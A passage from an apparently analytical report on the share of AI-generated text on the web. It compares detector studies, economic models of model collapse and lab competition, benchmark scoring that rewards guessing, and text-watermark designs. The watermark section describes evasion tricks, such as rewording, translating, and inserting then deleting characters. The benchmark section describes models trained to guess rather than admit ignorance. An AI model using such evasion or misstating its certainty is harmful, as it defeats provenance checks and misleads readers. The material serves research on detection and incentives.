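The headline figure depends mostly on one detector, Open Pangram. A second detector, Binoculars, uses a different method, measuring how predictable a text is to a language model, and it flagged only 8 to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the most recent crawls.

### Where AI-generated text appears

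Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a site. The most central tier has about 900 sites, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two least central tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the most central tier contained AI-generated text, compared with 27.5% in the least central tier, which holds 90% of sites.

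The two least central tiers account for 78.8% of the net increase since December 2021, but they also hold 70.5% of the pages. With the mix of tiers held fixed, the share of AI-generated pages rose by 24 percentage points in those two tiers and by 16 points in the rest. AI-generated text is spreading across the whole web, somewhat faster in the least central tiers, and over too many small sites for anyone to list by hand.

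A page count gives the rabbit breeder's page the same weight as one on a site that millions of people visit. PageRank can crudely correct for this, since it can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on each site. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the AI share between 16 and 21% when the tiers are weighted by PageRank instead of page count. People don't follow links at random, but they probably see less AI-generated text than a crawler collects.

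Language matters about as much as centrality. An estimated 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-generated text, compared with 20.2% of pages that mixed English with another language and 17.0% of pages with no English. The last figure is the least certain, ranging from 13.3% to 18.4% across versions of the model, but the share was much higher for English-only pages in every version. Before any filtering, a lab that trains mainly on English pages would therefore have a higher share of pages containing AI-generated text than the overall 24%.

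The AI-generated share was 29.5% on .com sites, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Part of the gap arises because .com pages differ in language, length and centrality. When Visokay and colleagues gave every type of site the same mix of these traits, .com fell to 26.4%, .edu rose to 7.0% and .gov rose to 7.5%, so most of the gap remained.

### Why other counts differ

Published estimates run from under 10% to well over half. Most of the spread comes from what each study counts.

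The hardest disagreement to explain is with *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. It found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages from July 2026, less than a third of the figure above for English-only pages, even though it also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. The study didn't correct for detector errors, but this explains little of the gap, because correcting for them with a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.73 would raise its figure only to 12.5%.

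The choice of pages explains more of the difference. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text, and they estimate that the same detector would flag roughly 13 to 19% of all English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% falls below it. The detector flagged 5.2% of .com pages from before ChatGPT in their samples and about 1% in Pew's, so the two teams may also have used different cut-offs.

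Studies of new pages give higher numbers because they exclude everything people wrote before chatbots existed. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues' figure rises to 35%. But Pew Research Center notes that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and these are not a random subset. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also found about 35%, for English-language sites newly published by mid-2025. They took the oldest copy of each page in the Internet Archive and tested its longest paragraph with a commercial Pangram detector. The agreement between the two studies gives only limited support to the 35% figure, because their dates and samples differ and both detectors come from the same company.

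*More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), by the marketing agency Graphite, reported that AI-generated articles had overtaken human ones in November 2024. Graphite has since replaced that study with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), which averages three detectors instead of relying on one and finds an even split. Graphite counts only articles and lists, which are among the easiest things to produce with a chatbot. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) explains that an article counts as AI-generated only if the detectors attribute most of its text to AI writing or assistance. A 2025 study by the marketing-software company Ahrefs counted pages with any AI content and reported a much higher figure, 74% of new pages.

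Graphite also found that the share had been flat since early 2025, when Visokay and colleagues saw growth speed up. These findings can partly be reconciled, because the overall share can rise while the share among new pages stays constant. Suppose new pages replace a fifth of the crawl each year and half of them are AI-generated. Starting from zero, the overall share climbs to 10%, then 18%, then 24.4%. But the yearly gains shrink, from 10 points to 8 to 6.4. Accelerating growth requires something more, such as faster turnover or a rising AI share in pages that aren't articles, like product descriptions and small business sites.

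Even the high estimates are well below some forecasts. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 report in which Europol, the EU's police agency, expected 90% of online content to be AI-generated by 2026.

Newspapers are near the low end. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026) examined 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers, published in summer 2025. According to Visokay and colleagues' summary, about 9% of the articles showed AI use, and most of these were in small local papers. This resembles the pattern by centrality.

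*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counts whole sites instead of pages. It scores 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and classifies the site by the spread of its scores, so that mistakes on single pages matter less. The false positive rate has to be very low because most sites are human-written. If 5% of sites were mostly AI-generated and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human sites, roughly one in six flagged sites would be human-written. *DeGenTWeb* wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites.

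By this measure, AI-generated text dominated 25.0% of the sites first archived in the first half of 2025 but only 20.9% of those from early 2026. The share probably fell because the detector misses text from newer AI tools. In September 2026, He and Govindan built 67 sites with the latest AI tool from Wix, a website-building service. Their method missed all of them, as well as all the sites they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. This may be why Binoculars rarely agreed with Open Pangram on recent pages. Pangram's commercial detector recognised all the new Wix text they tested, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

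He and Govindan also searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025. AI-generated text dominated 13.6% of the sites they could classify in the results, and these sites ranked about as high as others. Graphite, by contrast, reports that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT. The two studies used different search engines and queries, and Graphite sells advice on search visibility, so neither result establishes how often people see AI-generated text when they search. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) look for AI-generated text among the sources that AI search engines cite. What they find depends on how those engines choose sources as well as on what is on the web.

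| Study | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Crawled pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English sites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
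| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026 | 21% |
| He and Govindan | Sites in Bing's how-to results, 2025 | 14% |

*Only the first figure is corrected for both kinds of detector error. The last two count sites whose text is mostly AI-generated.*

### AI-generated and low-quality text

None of these percentages measures damage. A dog walker who has a chatbot write her page may still give the right prices and opening hours, and people published plenty of spam before 2022. Dolezal and colleagues add that language models can help non-native speakers and people who struggle with writing take part online.

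The study also tested six common beliefs about how AI-generated text affects the web by checking whether each supposed effect was stronger in months with more of that text. It found support for two of them, that pages became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. AI-generated or AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another than human pages were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. The loss of variety is more worrying for labs, given what the collapse experiments found.

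Dolezal and colleagues found no significant correlation between the amount of AI-generated text and factual errors, a lack of links to sources, padding or uniform style. This is only weak evidence that the amount of AI text is unrelated to these problems, because with 33 monthly samples a correlation has to exceed about a third to be significant, so the method would miss modest effects. The style result also depends on how they measured similarity, which was by comparing the three-character sequences in different pages. Bestvater and colleagues instead counted particular habits and found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023 and that "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled, though it was still rare.

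Some AI-generated text is clearly junk. A study by He and Govindan found 18 sites, with more than 290,000 posts in total, whose advertising income went to one account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to a single invented author. Another 32 sites carried generic articles with links to a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings. But the sites dominated by AI-generated text also included those of plumbers, clinics and hobbyists writing about bird care or board games. About 80% of the AI-dominated sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of other sites, so the motive alone does little to separate the junk from the rest.

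## Do competing labs invest too little in output quality?

A dog walker who has a chatbot write her web page will notice wrong prices, and if the errors are frequent she will try another chatbot. She probably won't notice that the page reads like thousands of others, and she has little reason to care whether a crawler can detect that a model wrote it. Labs competing for her business therefore have a strong reason to get the prices right, but a much weaker one to make their text more varied or easier to identify as machine-written.

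### Visible and external quality

Quality is visible if paying customers notice its absence, and external if its absence harms only later readers and other labs. Labs compete hard on visible quality. OpenAI advertised professional output, coding, computer use and lower cost when it announced its November 2026 models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Labs also hear quickly about visible faults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves very hard problems but often misreads what users want. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had already promised to make upcoming models nicer to work with.

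Businesses that build on a lab's model will pay for visible quality too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a lab's model as a customer chatbot. Safety problems with the chatbot cost the agencies money, so they are willing to pay the lab for extra safety training or do it themselves. But in the model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), stronger price competition leads firms that adapt a lab's model to fine-tune it on less data.

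Marking is a clear case of external quality. So is variety, because a customer who sees one article can't tell that a thousand others received nearly the same one. Factual accuracy is partly external. A false answer harms the customer who acts on it, but if the customer publishes it unchecked, it also harms readers and, through the next web crawl, every lab.

According to the tragedy argument, rival labs supply too little external quality. In the four-lab game, each lab paid the full cost of marking its text but received only part of the benefit. Competition also raises that cost, because customers who dislike marks can leave for a lab that doesn't use them. A single owner of all four labs would have neither problem, though it could still ignore readers. A formal test of the argument would need a model in which several labs each choose how much external quality to supply. Most published economic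 models cover other choices.

### Models in which AI leaves people worse off

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) is about the people who use AI. In its model, people from a large population pair up to produce something, such as a class assignment or a research paper. Each person works by hand, does nothing, or delegates their part to an AI. Work by hand takes effort c_h and adds b/2 to what each partner receives. AI work takes less effort, c_a, and adds a/2. The value of AI work falls as more people use it: a = b − mx, where x is the share of people using AI and m is the severity of model collapse. People copy whoever is doing better.

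Take a task that people would do even without AI, which in this model requires b > 2c_h. Someone who switches to AI saves c_h − c_a in effort. Their work is worth mx less, but their partner bears half of that loss. People therefore keep switching until mx/2 = c_h − c_a, so the share using AI settles at x = 2(c_h − c_a)/m. The average payoff is then b − c_h − 2(c_h − c_a)²/m, which is always lower than the b − c_h they would get without AI. Baumann and colleagues prove more generally that if people would do a task without AI, and collapse is strong enough that some still do it by hand, introducing AI lowers average welfare.

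With the paper's own values (b = 4.5, c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5, m = 2), half the population ends up using AI and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. The best outcome would have an eighth of the population using AI, for a payoff of 2.53. People use four times the best amount because they ignore the harm to their partner and the harm to everyone else who uses the AI, each of which doubles use. If they ignored only the harm to other users, the savings and the damage would cancel exactly and the payoff would stay at 2.5. The loss therefore depends on ordinary free-riding between collaborators as well as on model collapse.

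For tasks that people wouldn't bother to do by hand, such as routine transcription, AI raises welfare in this model even when collapse is strong. But if people who get used to AI for routine work also use it for fiction or journalism, the losses there can outweigh the gains from routine work.

When AI is cheap, the theorem applies only if collapse is very severe. Some people keep working by hand only if m is greater than 2(c_h − c_a). If AI work costs 0.1 instead of 1.5, m must exceed 3.8, so AI output would have to lose about 84% of its value if everyone used it. Below that threshold everyone switches to AI, and they are worse off only if m exceeds the 1.9 they save, or about 42% of the value. *The Economics of Model Collapse* reports damage on that scale only at high synthetic shares. After ten generations, model quality is 15% lower with 30% synthetic data and 77% lower with 90%.

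In that paper's simulation, 16 rival developers buy training data from 1,024 producers, and model quality falls as the synthetic share of the supply rises. The developers choose which data to buy, but not how to mark or improve their own output, so they compete only as buyers.

The paper's remedy is a subsidy of KL/(2κ) for each unit of human-made data, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far generated data have drifted from human data and κ is the weight given to the cost of collapse. In the simulation, the subsidy cut the synthetic share from 41% to 22% and lowered model quality by 1.1%. Compulsory disclosure of where data came from cut the share to 28% and achieved about three quarters of the subsidy's welfare gain.

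The subsidy formula is hard to believe. For a given amount of drift, doubling the cost of collapse halves the subsidy, although a subsidy meant to prevent a harm should normally grow with the harm. The paper also gives a formula for the best watermark strength, (1 − ψ)KL/(2κψ), where ψ is the detection rate, and states that it equals the subsidy when detection is perfect, but at ψ = 1 the formula gives zero. The comparison of policies may still be informative because it comes from simulations, but the formulas do not show how large the subsidy should be.

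Any such subsidy also has to distinguish human-made from synthetic data, and sellers of synthetic data would have an incentive to claim the subsidy. The paper argues that when only producers know where their data came from, no scheme that relies on observing producers alone can always reach the best outcome. The subsidy would therefore probably need marking or some other outside check.

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) describes a different way for AI to leave users worse off. It is named after a traffic paradox in which adding a road can make everyone's journey longer. The paper models one AI firm and one forum similar to Stack Overflow. In each round, users choose between the two, and the firm decides whether to pay for retraining. The AI becomes less useful the longer it goes without retraining, and the forum becomes less useful as people leave it.

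In a simple version, the AI is worth 3 to each user when freshly trained, and its value halves with each round that passes without retraining. The forum is worth 1 to each user if everyone uses it and nothing if it is empty. Users always pick whichever option was worth more in the last round. Everyone starts with the AI, which leaves the forum empty, so even an outdated AI is better and the firm has no reason to pay for retraining. After six rounds, each user has received a total of 5.9 from the AI but would have received 6 from the forum, and the gap widens with every further round.

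This result is possible but far from inevitable. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's main example, the firm earns the most by retraining in seven of 20 rounds, and users still do better than they would with only the forum. A rival lab would also change the outcome, because it could win over users of an outdated model by offering a fresh one. Users can see whether a model is up to date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't seem to be relying on its customers having no alternative.

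The model also has no data commons, because retraining restores the AI to full quality no matter how few people still post on the forum. The forum's decline does harm users, but that harm is separate from the loss of training data.

*Market Design for AI* (2026) comes closer to the commons problem with what it calls a "curse of precision". Writers rely more on a model when it is good, so their work becomes more alike, and the firm's later models get worse by learning from it. This can happen even if the firm keeps acquiring fresh data from human creators. In this account, investing in visible quality damages external quality. The paper proposes an intermediary that negotiates with the AI firm on behalf of content owners and divides the royalties among them.

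### Models in which AI or competition raises quality

*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about forums like Stack Overflow. Volunteers there benefit from an answer no matter who writes it, so each is tempted to wait for someone else and answers only if the effort required is below some threshold. Gans then introduces an AI that instantly answers all the low-effort questions for free. The next volunteer is less likely to answer the questions that remain, so waiting is less attractive, and volunteers become willing to put in more effort than before.

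For example, suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, having an answer is worth 1 to a volunteer, and waiting one period reduces that value by 10%.

| Questions the AI answers | Questions people answer | Share of questions people answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cost up to 0.28 | 28% |
| Cost up to 0.20 | Cost from 0.20 to 0.38 | 18% |
| Cost up to 0.60 | Cost from 0.60 to 0.66 | 6% |

*Gans's model with made-up values. The costs leave out a part common to all questions, which the volunteer's personal reward exactly offsets.*

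At each step more questions get answers, as Gans predicts, but people write fewer of the answers. Gans doesn't regard this as a problem, because if the AI improves until people stop answering altogether, it can already answer everything they would have answered. That holds as long as the questions stay the same. A new programming language brings questions whose answers aren't in any existing model's training data, and by then the volunteers who would have answered them may be gone.

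Gans's conclusions differ from Taitler and Ben-Porat's because each model omits something important that the other includes. In Gans's model the AI never goes out of date, while in Taitler and Ben-Porat's it does, but people have no reason to write better answers once the easy questions are gone. Gans also acknowledges that a forum funded by advertising might lose too much traffic to cover its fixed costs, and that volunteers might resent giving free training data to commercial AI companies.

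The early evidence from Stack Overflow fits both models, because both predict a fall in the number of questions. Gans cites an estimate by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that ChatGPT's launch reduced the number of questions posted by 16%, and Noroozian and colleagues also reported a fall in activity. Gans also cites work by Gallea suggesting that the remaining questions were more complex and the answers possibly better. To decide between the models, we would need to know whether hard questions about new software still get good answers years later, and figures from ChatGPT's first months are too early to show this. Today's language models can also handle far harder questions than ChatGPT could at its launch, so the bottom row of the table is probably now more relevant.

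Neither model accounts for volunteers who use AI to write their contributions. An encyclopedia could keep all its contributors and still supply less human writing. Baumann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff on the rise of AI-generated content in Wikipedia. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers, and Gans notes that the ban seemed to have an effect.

Gans also finds that an AI company would pay volunteers to keep answering, but for too few answers. A payment makes every volunteer more willing to answer, so each has more reason to wait for the others, and part of the money is wasted. His model has only one AI company. With several, each would have even less incentive to pay, since rivals could crawl any answer posted in public.

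*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) studies variety in a model where producers use AI tools to make content and compete for an audience. Each producer earns less when others make the same thing. Suppose two illustrators can each draw either dragons or whales. Demand for dragons is worth 3 and demand for whales is worth 2, and if both draw the same animal they split the proceeds. An illustrator working alone would always draw dragons. When the two compete, each draws dragons 80% of the time and whales 20%.

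Together they then serve demand worth 3.6 on average, compared with 3 if both always drew dragons. The most they could serve is 3.8 on average, if each drew whales 40% of the time. They draw whales less often than that because when one illustrator switches to whales, the other gains more of the dragon market, and the one who switched gets no share of that gain. Raghavan proves more generally that having more competitors, or larger losses from producing the same thing, leads to more varied content, but still less varied than would be best for everyone.

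He tested this with six small open-weight models playing Scattergories, a word game where players name words that fit a category and start with a given letter, and duplicate answers earn less. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%, but Phi-3.5 did better when there were enough competitors. With more random sampling, Phi-3.5 produced many different valid answers, while Llama's extra variety came mostly from wrong answers. An ordinary benchmark would rank these two models in the wrong order for a competitive market. A lab could win customers by being different from the leading model.

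If Raghavan is right, competition makes variety a quality that the labs' customers can see, because they lose money when they sound like everyone else. This is probably true for illustrators and novelists. But the dog walker loses nothing if a dog walker in another city has almost the same page, and small sites like hers make up much of the web. The evidence so far, such as Dolezal and colleagues' comparison of AI-generated and human-written pages, points to less variety.

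| Model | Who makes the choices | Rival labs | Main assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | People choose human work, AI or no work | None | AI work gets worse as more people use it |
| *The Economics of Model Collapse* | Developers choose which data to buy | 16, only as buyers | Synthetic data lower model quality |
| Taitler and Ben-Porat | One firm chooses when to retrain, users choose AI or forum | None | The forum loses value as people leave |
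| Gans | Volunteers choose which questions to answer | None | The AI takes the easy questions and never goes out of date |
| Raghavan | Content producers choose an AI tool and how to use it | Rival tools, with fixed abilities | Producers lose money when their work is alike |

Labs don't choose how varied or identifiable their output is in any of the five models, so the models can't show whether four competing labs would do worse than one. They do show that individually sensible uses of AI can add up to a bad result, and under which conditions they don't. The argument that competition is to blame still rests mostly on the reasoning behind the four-lab game and on what labs have done.

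### Why models guess

Guessing is one aspect of output quality that outsiders can measure for each lab. When a model lacks a fact, it can answer "I don't know" or make up something plausible. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open-weight model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

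"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces false answers first to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't properly learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

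Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 70 correctly, and on the other 30 a guess has a 20% chance of being right. The first model leaves those 30 blank and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 6 more right and scores 76, but also gives 24 wrong answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model would score only 52.

A guess that is right with probability p gains p points on average and loses (1 − p) times the penalty. With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, a guess raises the expected score only if p is above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, only if p is above 75%.

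*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE. This matters less for programming, where a failed attempt is often easy to spot and may still be useful. For factual questions, a model trained to answer "I don't know" when uncertain scores six points lower in the example above, and rival labs can advertise the difference. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. They don't think adding a few tests for made-up answers would be enough, because labs would still compete on the main benchmarks.

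*Gaperon* (2025) analyses a similar race, but its players are rival model makers, unlike those in the five models above. Each maker decides how much benchmark material to put in its training data. Its gain depends on how much more it adds than the others do on average, so the gains cancel out if all add the same amount. The makers still face drawbacks such as weaker general abilities in their models and the risk of getting caught. Similarly, if every lab's model guesses, the rankings hardly change and users get more false answers.

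### What the guessing rates show

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, introduced a benchmark in November 2025 that penalises wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions covered 42 topics. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave much the same reason for the penalty as Kalai and colleagues, that scoring without one encourages labs to have their models attempt every question. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

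The "hallucination rates" that Artificial Analysis reported in autumn 2026 vary widely. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October, Artificial Analysis had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, respectively, at high effort.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. It is roughly how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, which implies wrong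 answers to about 12% of the questions. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's, even though it has the best net score.

A low rate can also reflect excessive caution. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, and the very small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%. The rate can also vary with the effort setting, as with Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

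Even so, differences this large rule out the strongest version of the claim, that competition forces every lab to let its models guess. Google sells to many of the same customers as OpenAI and appears on the same leaderboards, yet its models decline to answer far more often. But the differences don't show that labs invest enough in avoiding false answers. They may come from different training methods, or from different views of what customers want. There is also no AI monopoly to compare these labs with, and the test doesn't measure the harm to people who later read a false answer on someone's website.

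The changes over time are more informative. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the first version of the test, in late 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The later figure of 59% isn't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October. Both labs cut their rates sharply within about a year of a prominent benchmark starting to penalise wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues would have hoped. The test also counts towards Artificial Analysis' main ranking of models, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The timing is only suggestive, because the labs may have been responding to customers, who also dislike false answers.

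Labs often face no such customer pressure to mark their text, or face pressure not to. A benchmark could easily rank labs by how reliably others can identify their text, but a student or a marketing agency might use it to find the lab whose text is hardest to trace.

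## The text watermark OpenAI built and did not release

OpenAI spent about two years deciding whether to make ChatGPT's text traceable. In 2022 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He designed a watermark that hides a statistical signal in the choice of words, and the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype. Aaronson made the project public in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* and hoped that OpenAI would include the watermark in future GPT releases. By August 2024 the company had a working system but still hadn't released it.

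OpenAI could also have identified its text by storing every output and looking up suspicious passages, but Aaronson worried that such searches would reveal what other people had used the model for. It did release a classifier, a program trained to tell AI writing from human writing. Unlike watermarks, classifiers tend to get worse as models write more like people.

### Aaronson's method

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey" with little difference to the reader. A watermark replaces the random draw with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding words, but the choices still look random to anyone without the key.

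In Aaronson's method, the software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. It picks the candidate with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose "overcast" has p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, while "grey" has p = 0.4 and r = 0.8. "Overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or 0.31, and "grey" scores 0.8^(1/0.4), or 0.57, so the software picks "grey". After different words, the values of r would be different and the software might pick "overcast".

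Over many such choices, each word still appears as often as the model's probabilities specify. Picking the highest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the lowest (−ln r)/p. If r is uniformly random, (−ln r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p. When several such events are pending, the chance that a particular one happens first is its rate divided by the total rate. The rates here are the word probabilities, which add up to 1, so "overcast" is chosen 60% of the time and "grey" 40%.

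Aaronson explained the detector in an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023). The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. It recomputes r for each word of a text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). Without the watermark, r is random and each word adds 1 on average. In watermarked text, the chosen words tend to have a high r, so they tend to add more. The "grey" above adds 1.61, and a choice between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 adds 1.49 on average.

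If OpenAI had published the key so that anyone could run the detector, people could have adjusted a text until the detector no longer flagged it, or watermarked offensive text of their own to make OpenAI look responsible. Aaronson did not know how to build a watermark that anyone could check but only OpenAI could insert.

### Green lists and tournaments

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a different method, intended partly to help developers keep synthetic text out of training data. Before the model chooses each word, the software uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green words more likely to be chosen, so they appear more often than chance would predict.

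In one set-up, half the words are green, and the boost multiplies a green word's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, the probability of "grey" rises from 40% to 83%. A red word that had a probability of 99% before the boost is still chosen at least 93% of the time, so the boost rarely leads to a strange word choice.

The detector counts the green words. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, a text of T words written without the watermark should contain about γT of them. The test statistic is the excess divided by its standard deviation:

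z = (green words − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With half the vocabulary green, an unmarked 200-word text should contain about 100 green words. If it contains 130, z is 30/√50, or 4.2. Unmarked text scores above 4 only about 3 times in 100,000. With 4 as the threshold, Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 98.4% of watermarked texts of 200 tokens, which contained about 160 green tokens on average. In most of the texts they missed, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was repeating a human-written passage it had memorised.

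Boosting green words changes how often words appear. Averaged over all possible lists, the model would write "grey" 43% of the time instead of 40%. For this reason, *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) classifies the green-list method as biased and Aaronson's as unbiased.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which picks each word by a knockout tournament. The software draws a set of candidates from the model's probabilities, often including the same word several times, and pairs them at random. It uses the key and the preceding four tokens to assign each word a 0 or a 1. In each pair, the word with the higher number advances, with ties broken at random. The winners meet in further rounds, with new numbers each time, until one word is left. Three rounds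 need eight candidates. The experiments mostly used 30 rounds, which would need about a billion candidates, so a shortcut calculation has to replace the draws.

A single round between two candidates shows why this method is also unbiased. If "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so it wins 64% of the time. If the numbers are reversed, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", or 16% of the time. If the two words have the same number, "grey" wins 40% of the time. The four combinations of numbers are equally likely, so "grey" wins 40% of the time on average. The detector averages the numbers of the words in a text. Unmarked text averages 0.5, while choices like this one average 0.62.

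Google tested SynthID-Text on live users by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model. Across about 20 million responses, thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed from the unmarked model's by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. On a smaller model, the watermark slowed generation by 0.57%. In the four-lab game, then, engineering and speed should make up little of the marking cost k, and most of it would have to come from customers who object to being traceable.

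Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the version they tested makes different responses somewhat more alike. User ratings would miss this because they measure only what a person notices in a single answer. Variety matters for training data, so the watermark might slightly worsen one kind of pollution while making AI-generated text easier to filter out.

The tech news site 404 Media makes a different complaint in *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All*, accusing AI companies of treating words as interchangeable. A careful writer wouldn't choose between "overcast" and "grey" at random, but language models do this even without a watermark, so the objection is mostly to how they write in general.

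### Text with few choices

All three methods work only where the model can choose between words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark can't be added there. The same is true of a list of prime numbers and most computer code. If someone asks a model only to correct their grammar, the signal can appear only in the few words the model changes.

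Aaronson's watermark is much harder to detect in text where the model has few real choices between words. A choice between two equally likely words adds 1.5 to the detection score on average, compared with 1 for a word in unmarked text. A 200-word unmarked text scores about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. If every word in a watermarked text of that length were an even choice, it would score about 300 and be easy to distinguish. If only one word in ten were an even choice and the rest were fully predictable, it would score about 210, well within the normal range for human writing.

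The first kind of text needs 64 words to score, on average, four standard deviations above unmarked text. The second has a tenth as many choices per word, so it needs a hundred times as much text, or 6,400 words. Aaronson proved more generally that the length needed grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next word is. By contrast, cutting the acceptable error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the length.

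This limits how much of the web a watermark could help clean. Aaronson's prototype needed a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal, and a dog walker's page may be two paragraphs and a price list. Longer articles should be easier to identify. But Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, so the signal may weaken as models improve.

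### Why OpenAI held it back

The Wall Street Journal revealed the project in August 2024. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the Journal's report that OpenAI staff had debated the system for roughly two years and that it had been ready for about one. One person familiar with it said, "It's just a matter of pressing a button." The detector was reportedly 99.9% effective.

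OpenAI gave its own reasons on August 4 in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It had put audio and images first because it considered them riskier. It described the text watermark as highly accurate and resistant to local changes, but easy to defeat by translating the text or having another model reword it.

Light editing leaves much of the signal intact because each score depends on only a few neighbouring words. OpenAI's prototype used sequences of five tokens, so changing one word in ten, evenly spaced, would leave half the sequences unchanged. Another trick OpenAI mentioned removes almost all of the signal. A user asks the model to put a special character between every two words, then deletes the characters. The software computed its numbers from sequences that included those characters, so the detector gets unrelated numbers from the cleaned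 text.

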